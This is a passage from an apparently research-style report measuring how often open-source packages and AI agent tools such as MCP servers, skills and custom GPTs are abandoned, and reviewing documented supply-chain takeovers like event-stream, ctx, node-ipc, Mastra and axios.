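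Many users don't know that a package they depend on has been abandoned. Zhong and colleagues surveyed developers whose Python packages relied on something that its owners had publicly deprecated at least six months earlier. Two-thirds of the 106 who answered were unaware of the deprecation, and over two-thirds said that they rarely or never check. Keeping an abandoned package can also be a reasonable decision. Miller (2026) interviewed 22 developers and reports in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software* that many worry mainly about abandonment that would affect their own project. The 18 percent figure therefore means that most users keep a package after its maintainer has gone, but it doesn't measure negligence.

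### Downloads and private code

The best-known figure for continuing use comes from Aqua Security's *Deceptive Deprecation* (January 2024), which reported that npm delivers 2.1 billion downloads of deprecated packages a week. The figure is based on a broad definition of "deprecated". Of the 50,000 most downloaded npm packages, 8.2% were officially deprecated. Adding packages with archived repositories raised the share to 12.8%, adding those with broken GitHub links raised it to 15%, and adding those with no linked repository raised it to 21%. The 2.1 billion figure covers all of this 21%. The trade publication SC Media reported that even the 8.2% includes packages that are not deprecated themselves but depend directly on one that is.

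The fifth of top packages that count as abandoned on the widest definition receive about 110 billion downloads a year, or only about 2% of npm's estimated traffic in 2024. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that npm served 7.97 trillion downloads in 2025, up 65%, which implies about 4.8 trillion in 2024. Automated build systems fetch the same files repeatedly, and Sonatype warns against reading downloads as unique users. A more telling figure from Aqua Security's analysis is that 55,000 packages still depended directly on one officially deprecated package. Deleting such a package would break whatever relies on it, so npm advises maintainers to deprecate it instead.

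The evidence on private code comes from companies that sell remedies. Black Duck (2026) audited 947 commercial codebases and found that 93% contained at least one component with no development activity in two years. Modern codebases contain so many components that this share can be high even when few components are inactive. If 1% of all components were inactive and spread at random, a codebase with 265 components would have a 93% chance of containing at least one inactive component.

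The share of components is more informative. Sonatype and HeroDevs, which sells support for discontinued software, examined over 3,000 component lists from large organisations. They included indirect dependencies, which Miller and colleagues had left out. Between 5% and 15% of components were at the end of their life, meaning that their version would get no further fixes. A component can reach this point without its project being abandoned, because active projects also retire old versions, and users can then upgrade. Sonatype counts over 81,000 package versions that have known flaws and no prospect of a fix.

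Companies that look for abandoned components by checking whether they have the newest version will miss many of them. Panter and Eisty tested this on 11,047 packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Of the packages that looked low-risk by version lag alone, 62.2% became high-risk when the assessment also included signs of maintenance. The reclassified packages' repositories had gone an average of five and a half years without a commit, though some of these packages may be finished rather than abandoned.

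### Packages written with AI

Nobody appears to have published an abandonment rate for packages written by AI, although AI may soon write most new packages. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) cites estimates that by early 2026 developers were using coding agents in nearly 30% of GitHub projects and over 75% of new ones. The closest evidence on abandonment concerns vibe coding, in which a person describes the software and an AI writes most of it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that people typically build such applications in short, intense bursts, and that 984 of 8,695 web applications (11%) were live. Few other programs depend on these applications, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how many packages are abandoned.

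Counts of abandoned packages can miss software written in a short burst. Miller and colleagues' inactivity test requires two years of regular work before activity stops, so it excludes software that somebody wrote in three weeks and never touched again. Hasan and colleagues' exclusion of libraries with a single release has a similar effect. Researchers tightened these rules to avoid false alarms, but the rules would undercount the kind of abandonment that AI may be making more common.

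Rapid growth also distorts the rates. According to Sonatype, packages added in 2025 made up 26% of PyPI's catalog and 13% of npm's. None of them could have been inactive for two years, so they increase the total but not the number counted as abandoned. This lowers the rate even if maintainers' habits haven't changed. If new packages are now abandoned as early as the Java libraries were, the rate will rise again in 2027 and 2028.

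It is unclear whether AI will lead to many more abandoned packages. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, show that public software creation rose sharply from around early 2025, and argue that researchers should measure continued use and maintenance instead of counting new projects. They also cite a theoretical model in which AI tools use open-source code without sending feedback or other rewards back to its maintainers, which would give them less reason to continue. However, *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) found no detectable break after ChatGPT's release in how much other software came to depend on contributors' work. That comparison covers only people who were contributing before the release, so it leaves out those who started because AI made it easy. The study also found that most packages never gain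 any dependents, which would limit the harm if many were abandoned.

### What the rates cannot say about attacks

An abandonment rate measures how many packages are neglected, not how often they are attacked. Combining the two is difficult, as the eight attacks that Vaidya and colleagues collected show. Six of the attacks went through an existing package or its owner's account. Vaidya and colleagues described three of those six packages as unmaintained, a fourth as seldom updated, and the other two as well maintained.

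Three in six is more than three times the 15% that Miller and colleagues found among widely used packages, which would suggest that attackers strongly prefer neglected ones. It is also below the 61% of all npm packages that met the one-year rule, which would suggest no preference. The 15% figure is probably the fairer comparison because attackers mostly want packages with many users. But the two studies define neglect differently, and six cases that reached the news are too few to support a conclusion. Black Duck reports that 34% of supply chain attacks on organisations used hijacked legitimate packages, but doesn't say how many of those packages had lost their maintainers.

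Vaidya and colleagues thought that choosing an unmaintained package might prolong an attack, but called the evidence "too limited for quantitative analysis". In the same six cases, the attacks on the two well-maintained packages were discovered after one and a half and three days, and those on the three unmaintained packages after 46 days, 20 days and less than a day.

Inactivity is also a poor guide to whether a stranger could take over an author's account. An author who has released nothing since 2019 may have a well-protected account, and an active author may have reused a leaked password or let their email domain expire. Registries can check for some of these weaknesses, but none of the studies of abandonment did.

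The exposure figures are a better guide to the damage a takeover could do. Four in five of the active projects that Miller and colleagues followed still depended on the abandoned package years later. If their version ranges were as permissive as those in the security-fix sample, about 70% would accept an attacker's release that looked like a small fix, unless a lockfile pinned an earlier version.

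## How many agents, plugins and tool servers are abandoned

Miller and colleagues could estimate how many npm packages were abandoned because they had years of activity to examine. Nobody has that for tool servers, because Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 and most of the servers in its official registry are only a few months old. Researchers have instead mainly counted listings that lead nowhere and programs that don't start. There are many of these, but it is not known what share are abandoned tools.

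### A crawl of six marketplaces

Guo and colleagues crawled six MCP marketplaces between 26 July and 12 September 2025. They report 17,630 raw entries, of which 49.1% were valid. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different figures of 17,313 entries and 8,401 valid ones, or 48.5%. Three quarters of the servers on Cursor Directory were valid, compared with 43% on MCP.so and 26% on MCP Market.

The invalid half is a mixture. The filter removed:

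- placeholder repositories, with one initial commit and an empty README;
- forks, meaning copies of somebody else's repository, that nobody had changed since copying them;
- projects that matched a standard template;
- projects whose last commit was more than twelve months old.

It also flagged projects with fewer than five source files or no documentation. Only the rule about the last commit concerns abandonment. A placeholder never worked, so it had no users, and an unchanged fork doesn't show whether the original is maintained. Ines's calendar server might work well with only four files. The paper gives only a combined total for all the rules, so abandoned projects could be most of the invalid half or very little of it.

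Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which is hard to believe. MCP was released less than ten months before the crawl ended, so a repository with no commits for over a year can't contain an MCP server. The filter should also have removed every project that had been idle for that long. The paper explains neither problem. A possible but unconfirmed explanation is that some marketplace entries linked to the repository of an older product that the server connects to.

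Later data cast further doubt on the 21.9% figure. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub in June 2026 for repositories whose names or descriptions suggested a connection with MCP. Of the 132,153 that contained code and had at least one commit after their creation, only 426 had shown no activity since 1 January 2025. If 21.9% of Guo and colleagues' 8,060 servers, or about 1,765, had gone quiet before MCP existed, the search should have found most of them, and the inactive count would be well above 426. The search excluded archived repositories, and some owners may have returned to their projects, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 21.9% is better left out of any estimate of abandonment.

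### Why an inactivity rule fails on the official registry

Kraishan's August 2026 census of 21,643 servers suggests much less abandonment, with the median repository last changed only sixteen days earlier. However, the median excludes repositories that no longer exist, which are the most likely to have been abandoned, because they have no date of last change. Many of the servers were also new to the registry, and people have usually edited a server's code shortly before publishing it.

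*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructed the registry's history from 120 saved copies and found that the number of active servers grew from 3,510 on 30 April 2026 to 18,966 on 28 July. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry had 49,562 records by 24 October. It randomly sampled 1,000 remote servers from the registry. Of the 991 whose history could be retrieved, 581 had first appeared after late August.

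These numbers put a ceiling on what a one-year rule could find. A server that had been listed for a year by 24 October must already have been there on 30 April, when the registry held 3,510. Even if the owners of all of those had walked away, the abandonment rate would be

3,510 ÷ 49,562 ≈ 7%.

No MCP server can yet meet the rule that Miller and colleagues used for npm, which requires two years of regular work followed by two years of inactivity. Even a server published on the day of MCP's release could not meet it before November 2028. If Ines had listed her server in June 2026 and left for her new job in July, it would still have counted as maintained in October under every rule that requires a year of inactivity.

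A shorter window doesn't solve the problem. Bharti found that three quarters of the registry's entries didn't change over 89 days, but a correct entry has no reason to change, and the server's code can change every day without affecting it. The registry's publication date can't show how long a server has existed either, because it resets whenever a new version appears. Bharti's first analysis relied on that date and produced a plausible but wrong result.

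Entries also rarely leave the registry. Of the 19,099 different server names Bharti saw over the 89 days, all but 133 were still active at the end. The registry's total is therefore close to a count of every server ever published there.

### Links, packages and addresses that fail

A more direct approach is to test whether what a listing points to works. Kraishan checked whether the source repositories that servers declare still exist. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly drew 400 of the 7,258 active servers that run locally from npm and tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying a password. Wang and colleagues contacted their 1,000 remote servers twice, a month apart.

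| Test | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the declared repository exist? (17,190 servers) | August 2026 | 14.8% (2,548) do not resolve |
| Does the local server start? (400 servers) | August 2026 | 48.8% start, 37.5% fail, 13.3% need credentials, 0.5% have no available package |
| Does the remote address respond? (1,000 servers) | October 2026 | 4.0% unreachable |
| The same 1,000 addresses | November 2026 | 11.9% unreachable |

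A missing repository is the most suggestive of these results, because people who give up on a project do sometimes delete it. But the owner may also have renamed it, made it private or entered the link wrongly, and the server may be running all the same. A further 4,453 servers in the census had no usable GitHub link to check. (A dead link matters for another reason, which is that a stranger can sometimes claim the account name behind it.)

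Afsar's failures are harder to interpret. Each server got only one attempt, so a temporary network fault counted as a failure, and 48.8% is a lower bound on the share that could ever start. The test was also strict. Only 16 of the 24 reference and popular servers that Afsar picked by hand passed it. Because the registry was less than a year old, many of the failing servers had probably never worked on any machine but their author's. A user can't run a server in either case, but the failure rate includes bad releases, so it doesn't measure abandonment.

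The number of unreachable remote servers rose from 40 to 119, largely because encrypted connections to one hostname, shared by many listings, failed in November. That failure accounts for 47 of the unreachable servers and may have been temporary. Without those servers, the unreachable share rose from 4.2% to 7.6%, and about 4% of the servers that had responded in October (38 of 913) were unreachable a month later.

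A disappearance rate of 4% a month may not amount to 40% a year. Bharti found a similar gap for changes to registry entries. The daily rate of change implied that 36% of entries would change within a month, but only 12% did, because the same few servers kept changing. The least reliable servers probably disappear first, after which the monthly rate falls. Some servers also come back. Of the 40 that were unreachable in October, six responded in November.

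Wang and colleagues checked the registry for the 86 servers that had given a readable response in October but not in November, mostly because they had become unreachable. The registry still listed 78 of them at the same address. Three had a new address, and five were no longer listed.

Servers outside the registry become unreachable much faster. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers exposed to the internet, reports that 193 of 464 confirmed servers were unreachable about three days later. It attributes this to short-lived deployments on shared hosting platforms. Someone who shuts down a test server after an afternoon has cleaned it up rather than abandoned it. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached only 76 of 179 listed addresses, with a lower rate on the marketplace Smithery (37%) than in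 the official registry (69%). These figures deserve little weight because the sample is small and Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, three months before the official registry opened.

A server that responds may still have no maintainer. MCP's July 2026 revision offers a rough test, because it changed how a client opens a connection and somebody has to update each server to support the new method. In November, 400 of the 549 servers whose protocol Wang and colleagues could identify still showed only the old one. An old protocol doesn't prove neglect, though. Among 395 servers that stayed on it, 77 had changed their self-reported version number within the month, so somebody was evidently still working on them. Their maintainers may not have got round to the new protocol, or may have seen no hurry, since no date has been set for retiring the old versions.

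### Skills that moved

Holzbauer and colleagues found broken references while collecting skills in early 2026. For 21,800 skills, the marketplace pointed to a location in a repository that no longer held the skill. That is about a fifth of the 112,631 entries on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, the two marketplaces that send users to GitHub. They also found 3,991 repositories that no longer contained the skills Skills.sh listed for them, and 188 that had become private or required a login.

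Holzbauer and colleagues attribute the 21,800 broken links to owners reorganising their repositories. An owner who reorganises folders is still working on the project, so most of these links are, if anything, evidence of maintenance. The researchers also found 77,456 skills in the repositories behind Skills.sh that they had not retrieved through its listings, and some of the missing skills are probably among them under a new path. The 188 closed repositories are more likely to have been abandoned, although a company may close its source and keep developing the product.

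Skills.sh is especially prone to stale links because it adds a skill to its list when somebody downloads it with the marketplace's command-line tool and has usage reporting switched on. The skill's author may never learn of the listing, and so would have no reason to correct it after moving a file.

On ClawHub, which keeps its own copies, the researchers retrieved all 16,755 of the skills they had indexed, but that doesn't show whether anybody maintains them. Counts of broken links mostly reflect where the files are kept. A skill uploaded to ClawHub would still download if its author never came back, whereas a skill on Skills.sh would show up as a broken link if its author, still active, renamed a folder.

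Repository activity is a poor guide to whether a skill has been abandoned. Holzbauer and colleagues examined repositories containing skills that security scanners had flagged, and found them similar to a random set in age, size and activity. Nearly half (47.4%) had changed within the past week, but a repository may hold a large project and one forgotten skill. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill describing how to use a piece of software can become wrong when the software changes, with no error to prompt a repair. Edits to the skill itself don't show that it still works, either. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a large study of skills on GitHub, many changes refine or complete the text, while verification and recovery from failures remain underdeveloped. People may therefore be editing skills that nobody has tested for months.

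None of these studies counts plugins separately. Since a plugin can bundle skills and tool servers, it can break in any of the ways described above.

### Custom GPTs and coding agents

Since November 2023, OpenAI has let users make custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and sometimes connections to outside services. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, followed three stores that list them from January to October 2024 and found that only 25% of the apps ever received an update. When they tried to open the 10,000 most used GPTs in February 2024, 2,294 were no longer public, possibly because their creators had deleted them or made them private. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), which used a 5% sample of a larger catalogue, reports another 1,813 that were inaccessible or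 missing from the store.

Neglect was probably less common than the 25% figure suggests. Most GPTs are instructions that OpenAI runs on its own machines, and instructions for writing cover letters can stay useful for a long time. Only 2.6% of the popular GPTs that Zhang and colleagues could open called an outside service, which somebody has to keep running. But even among the most popular apps, nearly a quarter were gone within three months.

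*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that the least used GPTs tended to have gone longer without an update relative to their age. The paper suggests that rare updates may contribute to low use. Low use could just as easily lead to rare updates, since authors have little reason to update a GPT that no one uses.

The closest figures for agents in working software projects come from *GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of coding agents that run inside automated GitHub workflows, for example when someone proposes a code change. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, it estimates that 10% of repositories remove all such workflows within a month of adopting them, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. Some repositories removed their workflows as a group. Thirty-three belonging to the software company Pulumi did so together, and 32 related projects in the R programming language stopped using theirs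 on the same day in September 2026.

These agents were deliberately switched off. A forgotten agent would count as retained because its workflow file is still there. The 56% of repositories that keep their agents for a year must include both those that rely on them and those where nobody remembers them, and the retention curve doesn't show how many there are of each.

None of these methods can count the agents that companies run internally, because they all depend on public stores, repositories and addresses. To count its ownerless agents, a company would need a list of all its agents and the person responsible for each, which it could compare with its staff records and the credentials that still work. A survey of managers would be a weak substitute, because managers have lost track of these agents.

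### How many neglected tools have users

The best public evidence on who uses tool servers comes from Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*. They gathered 78,302 candidate server projects from marketplaces, package registries and code searches up to June 2026. They also searched public repositories for configuration files, which tell a host program which servers to connect to. They found 9,200 server declarations and matched 5,975 of them to projects on their list. Removing duplicates left 5,138 pairs of a repository and a server it uses.

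The 5,138 matched pairs cover at most 6.6% of the 78,302 servers, and the true share must be lower because popular servers appear in many pairs. But about a third of the declarations had no match, and the method also misses people who keep their settings on their own computers, where researchers can't see them, such as someone who connects a chat program to a calendar server. Some of the users it does find may have stopped using the server without deleting the configuration file.

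Chidambaram and colleagues' data support this. Of the 131,727 MCP-related repositories that passed their activity filter, three quarters had fewer than three stars, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 commits. Use was even more concentrated in the GPT stores, where Zhang and colleagues found that 1% of apps accounted for 90% of daily use. So most neglected agent tools probably have no users apart from their authors, though a few may have many.

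To estimate exposure for npm, Miller and colleagues needed the date each package was abandoned and the projects that depended on it that day. For tool servers, the dataset from Tounoussi and colleagues partly identifies the dependent projects, since it links servers to the repositories that configure them and includes commit histories. But they have not yet checked how often a declaration is matched to the wrong server, and they collected issues and proposed changes only for the 13,966 server projects on GitHub with at least ten stars. Reliable abandonment dates for the servers will take a few more years without activity to establish.

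## How abandoned packages have been taken over

Incident reports describe four ways strangers have taken over packages through neglect. An owner handed the project to a volunteer, an owner's email domain lapsed and somebody else registered it, an owner gave up an account name and somebody else took it, or an attacker got into an account that its holder no longer used. Some of these projects were still actively maintained, and only one person's account had been neglected.

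### A volunteer who turned out to be hostile

event-stream, an npm package for processing data in streams, had received only cosmetic changes for a couple of years when a stranger offered to help maintain it. According to the security company Snyk, the original maintainer agreed and gave the stranger publishing rights. The package still had a large audience. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020), in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, a study of 174 malicious packages, report that 1,600 other packages used it and that it had about 1.5 million downloads a week.

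The new maintainer released version 3.3.6 on 9 September 2018. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the release added one dependency, a small package called flatmap-stream, which later carried the malicious code. The code took effect only in the build process of Copay, a bitcoin wallet application, so most developers who installed event-stream were not harmed. In Copay, it planted a routine to steal the private keys of wallets holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that none of its public releases contained the code, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did.

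npm removed the malicious release on 26 November, 78 days after it appeared. Snyk's timeline shows that a user had raised a question about the package on 19 November and that another suspected an attack the next day. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, date the first public warning to 5 October, but Snyk's timeline has nothing that early.

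The attacker did not have to break into anything, because the maintainer handed over the package. Passing a neglected package to a volunteer is also how such packages survive, so the handover would not have looked suspicious. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) later reported that 62% of the same maintainer's packages were inactive and that more than 30,000 packages depended directly on the collection. A maintainer in that position has good reason to accept help.

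### An email domain that lapsed

ctx was a small Python package whose only release dated from December 2014. The owner's email address used a private domain, and at some point the registration of that domain ran out. On 14 May 2022 a stranger registered it and, twelve minutes later, reset the password of the owner's PyPI account, which had no second login factor. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* reconstructs the sequence from PyPI's logs.

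The attacker now controlled the whole project and could delete old releases. The new versions collected environment variables, which often hold passwords and cloud keys, and sent them to an outside server. On 21 May the attacker deleted the 2014 files and uploaded a replacement with the same version number, 0.1.2, in its file name. A project that had pinned the version number but not the file's fingerprint could therefore have received the malicious file too.

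PyPI's administrators removed everything on 24 May after several people reported the takeover, nearly ten days after the first malicious upload. They estimated 27,000 downloads of malicious versions. That figure greatly overstates the number of victims, because most of the increase in downloads came from mirrors, which copy new releases automatically, and requests from ordinary installers did not rise. Only one other PyPI project declared ctx as a dependency.

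The same route probably explains an attack on node-ipc, an npm package that lets programs exchange messages. On 14 May 2026, three malicious versions were published from the account of one of its twelve maintainers. The account had published nothing for 1,476 days and had never released node-ipc before. Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, traced its email address to the domain of a company that seems to have closed, and found that somebody had re-registered the domain on 10 March and set it up to receive mail. The Hacker News (2026), citing another researcher, dates the re-registration to 7 May. Carta acknowledges that nobody outside npm can confirm a password reset, and Snyk treats the domain as a lead, not proof.

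The node-ipc code collected login keys and cloud credentials. According to Carta, it ran only in programs whose main file had one particular name, so it may have had a narrow target. OSV's *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), a public malware advisory, appeared only two and a half hours after the releases.

### Exposed accounts and actual attacks

Zahan and colleagues tried to measure how many npm accounts were open to this kind of takeover. They collected the metadata of 1.63 million packages on 7 June 2021 and extracted about 93,000 email domains from the maintainers' addresses. An automated query to a domain seller marked 5,346 of them as available. A spot check showed that many of these were not for sale, so the researchers checked all 5,346 by hand and confirmed that 2,818 were. Maintainers with addresses at those domains owned 8,494 packages, about 0.5% of npm.

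Most of those packages had few users, with an average of 2.4 direct dependents and 53,000 downloads a year. Among the 14,892 most used packages, 33 (0.2%) had a maintainer with a lapsed domain. Any one of those could still have caused a lot of damage, since together the 33 had more than 12,600 direct dependents.

The survey does not show that an attacker could have entered all 2,818 accounts, or that anyone did. Zahan and colleagues did not test any accounts, and they reported their findings to npm. A takeover would also have required the account to use the published address and to have no second login factor, and the researchers could not check either condition. The count could be too low, because their automated query probably missed some lapsed domains and a survey of domains for sale cannot find those that a stranger has already bought. On either date given for node-ipc, the maintainer's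 domain would have looked normal again at least a week before the attack.

Few attacks by this route are documented compared with the thousands of exposed accounts. ctx is a clear case, and node-ipc is a probable one. Two-factor authentication may have protected many accounts, and npm may have acted on the list. Attackers may also have decided that a package with two dependents wasn't worth the price of a domain. Some attacks on obscure packages may have gone unnoticed, so the true number could be higher.

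### A name that somebody else reused

Owners sometimes delete or rename an account while other services still point to the old name. Ohm and colleagues call an attack on such a name "use after free", borrowing the name of a programming error in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back.

The best-known example, phpass, came to light during the ctx investigation. phpass is a PHP library for storing passwords safely, and its package on Packagist, the PHP registry, had not changed since August 2012, according to The Hacker News (2022). CNCF TAG Security's *PyPI Library ctx and PHP's PHPass compromised due to account takeover* attributes the two compromises to a lapsed email domain and a lapsed GitHub account. The domain belonged to ctx, so the GitHub account must be the one behind phpass. Packagist points to code on GitHub instead of hosting it, so the attacker could change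 the code by controlling its GitHub location, without access to Packagist.

Nobody noticed the phpass compromise until investigators searched for the server address to which ctx had been sending stolen data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *ctx Python Library Updated with "Extra" Features* records that the same address appeared in phpass's code. If the attacker had used a different server for each package, the compromised phpass might have stayed online longer. CNCF TAG Security puts the effect at roughly 2.5 million downloads, but that seems to be phpass's lifetime total, and most of those downloads would have contained the original, harmless code.

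### An idle account in a busy project

On 17 June 2026 an attacker used a single npm account to publish malicious versions of more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The account belonged to a former contributor who had released early test versions until the beginning of 2025. Snyk reports that the project never revoked the account's access, and that npm doesn't cancel publishing rights because of inactivity. The account's email address had been changed to one at an anonymous mail service, which Snyk interprets as a sign that someone took over the account, not that the contributor turned hostile. It is less clear how the attacker got into the account.

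The only change in each malicious release was an added dependency that imitated a popular date library. The dependency ran during installation, so developers who installed a Mastra package were exposed even if they never used it. Microsoft (2026) found that it opened the machine to remote control and looked for cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft's monitoring detected the first altered package about eight minutes after publication because someone had published it by hand instead of through the project's usual automated process. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group.

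Mastra was not abandoned, and any test for abandonment would have shown that. Its weakness was its list of people with publishing rights. Suppose Ines had once let a colleague publish her calendar package and the colleague had since changed careers. Even if she fixed bugs every week, someone who took over the colleague's unwatched account could replace her work.

Removing such people helps only if nobody restores their access. In July 2025 attackers took over the account of a former maintainer of the npm package "is", then posed as npm support staff and tricked the current maintainer into giving the account its rights back. The security company Endor Labs reports that the attackers said the account had been removed because of missing two-factor authentication.

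Attackers can also take over inactive packages by stealing a maintainer account that is still in use. Zahan and colleagues found that 70% of npm's most depended-on maintainers owned at least one inactive package. In November 2021, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish malicious versions of coa and rc, two npm packages that Zahan and colleagues describe as inactive. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers obtained the account, but both packages had fewer maintainers afterwards.

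### Attacks on packages that people still maintained

Many of the large attacks of 2025 and 2026 did not depend on neglect. Attackers deceived maintainers who were at work, or stole their credentials:

- In July 2025 a phishing campaign, which used a fake website to collect passwords, reached users of PyPI. The owner of the package num2words had to remove two malicious releases and a suspicious access token, according to PyPI (2025).
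- In September 2025 a phishing message to one npm maintainer led to malicious versions of 18 popular libraries, as *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) recounts.
- Later in 2025 the Shai-Hulud worms spread through npm. A worm copies itself, in this case by stealing publishing credentials from infected machines and using them to release more infected packages.
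- In March 2026 a campaign hit Trivy, LiteLLM, Telnyx and Checkmarx, according to Datadog Security Labs.

Taking over a package with an active maintainer can require a lot of work, as the attack on axios at the end of that month shows. Axios is a JavaScript library for web requests, and Datadog counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. According to the lead maintainer's account, quoted by Solar Designer (2026) on the oss-security mailing list, the attackers posed as a company's founder and staff for about two weeks. They invited the maintainer to a convincing chat workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date, and installing the fake update gave the attackers control of the machine.

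The malicious versions were online from 00:21 to 03:15 UTC on 31 March. Users reported them within the hour, and the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another collaborator noticed, told the users about the deletions and contacted npm, but an abandoned project would have had no collaborator to do so.

Microsoft attributes the axios attack to Sapphire Sleet as well. The group targeted an active lead maintainer in March and a forgotten contributor's account in June, which suggests that it wanted to reach many users and took whatever access it could get. Neglect probably affects the effort an attack takes more than the choice of target. The axios attack took two weeks of deception, while the stranger who took over ctx controlled the account within 15 minutes of buying the domain.

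| Incident | State of the package | Account that published the malicious release | Time online or until noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| event-stream, 2018 | Barely changed for about two years | New volunteer's | Removed after 78 days |
| ctx, 2022 | No release for over seven years | Owner's, apparently idle | Removed after nearly 10 days |
| node-ipc, 2026 | Last release 21 months earlier | Co-maintainer's, silent for four years | Advisory after 2.5 hours |
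| Mastra, 2026 | Active | Former contributor's, idle for over a year | Noticed after about 8 minutes |
| axios, 2026 | Active | Lead maintainer's, in use | Removed after about 3 hours |

The dates of the attacks explain the differences in the last column as well as neglect does, because several companies now scan new releases within minutes and few did so in 2018. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, which ends in 2019, the median malicious package was available for 67 days before anyone publicly reported it. The longest-lived, rpc-websocket, took over an abandoned package and lasted 1,216 days. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs twelve attacks with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026 and finds a median of 3.1 hours online. Popularity matters too, since node-ipc was as neglected as some of the older cases but had enough users for somebody to check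 it.

### What share of attacks involved abandoned projects

The share is unknown. Several researchers have sorted past attacks into categories, but none of the categories separates abandoned projects from maintained ones.

Ohm and colleagues came closest to classifying attacks by pathway. Of their 174 malicious packages, 61% were typosquats, which are new packages with names resembling popular ones and so need no takeover. Infected existing packages came second. For most of these, they could not determine how the attacker got in, because the evidence had disappeared from the repositories or had never been published. They also say their data cannot show why attackers choose one package over another. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) cites a simpler scheme of typosquatting, account hijacking and social engineering, in which typosquatting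 was again the most common. That scheme would classify both event-stream and a trick played on a busy maintainer as social engineering.

*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) presents a larger and newer collection, but it does not help on this point. It sorts 999 incidents from 2018 to 2026 into five classes: misleading names, disguised code, code that runs during installation, attacks on automated build systems, and public packages that impersonate private ones. There is no class for account takeover, so a case like Mastra would have to go under one of these. The classes are also nearly equal in size, with 185 to 224 incidents each. Real attacks are unlikely to divide so evenly, so the proportions probably reflect how Niloy built the collection.

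Santos-Grueiro reconstructed twelve real takeovers but did not record whether the packages were maintained. At least one, the coa and rc incident, involved packages that other researchers call inactive. The sample is weak evidence of how common takeovers of inactive packages are, because Santos-Grueiro selected the incidents from public write-ups and included only those involving stolen credentials. This deliberately excluded handovers like event-stream's.

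Santos-Grueiro also took a census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. It covers 1,654 attacked packages from only 33 incidents. Sixteen incidents hit one package each, and the other 17 were waves that hit the remaining 1,638. Any share calculated from the census would therefore depend heavily on whether one counts packages or incidents. A worm publishes to every package its stolen credentials can reach, including those that an active maintainer has not touched for years, so a count of packages could include many neglected ones even if no attacker had sought them out.

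The census also leaves out packages with fewer than three versions published a month or more before the attack. This rule excludes packages that were malicious from the start, but also those whose authors gave up early. ctx had a single release before its takeover, so a similar package on npm would not appear.

Even a reliable figure for how many hijacked packages were inactive would need to be compared with the rate among popular packages generally. Zahan and colleagues found that 38% of npm's most used packages had gone two years without a change, though some were presumably finished. If attackers chose popular packages without regard to maintenance, about 38% of their targets would be inactive. Three of the six packages in Vaidya and colleagues' small sample were inactive, which is compatible with that.

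Far fewer packages have inactive maintainers than have gone without updates. Zahan and colleagues found 645 popular packages, about 4%, on which no maintainer had been active anywhere on npm for two years. Because these packages are rarer, a few attacks through them would be stronger evidence that abandonment raises the risk than the same number through packages that had only gone without updates. To count such attacks, researchers would need to record when the publishing account was last used before each attack, as well as when the package last changed. Carta did this for node-ipc and Snyk did it for Mastra by reconstructing the account's history from npm's public publishing records, so researchers could do the same for at least some of the attacks in the census.

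## Whether abandoned agent tools have been taken over

Public reports up to early December 2026 appear to contain no confirmed takeover of an abandoned tool server, skill or agent. Researchers have found several hundred listings that a stranger could have claimed. The closest known case is the abandoned Outlook add-in whose web address an attacker took over. Attackers who targeted agent users directly mostly published fake tools or copies of popular ones.

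### Server listings that lead to a vacant name

A marketplace that only links to GitHub can keep listing a server after its owner has given up the account name in the link. The same weakness exposed the PHP library phpass. In late June and early July 2025, Li and Gao looked for it on four such marketplaces, which had 52,539 server listings in total. They found 1,379 dead links, and for 212 of these (15%), the owner's GitHub account no longer existed and somebody else could have registered its name.

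Another 304 listings had links that worked only because GitHub forwarded visitors from the owners' old account names to their new ones. The old names were free, and a stranger who took one could have put different code behind the listing. Many of these servers were probably not abandoned, since in 139 cases Li and Gao found the same server listed again under the new account name. Anyone who still used the old listing was exposed even if the server was well maintained. Removing dead links would not solve this problem, since MCP Store had very few dead links (0.18%) but more than half of the 304 forwarded ones.

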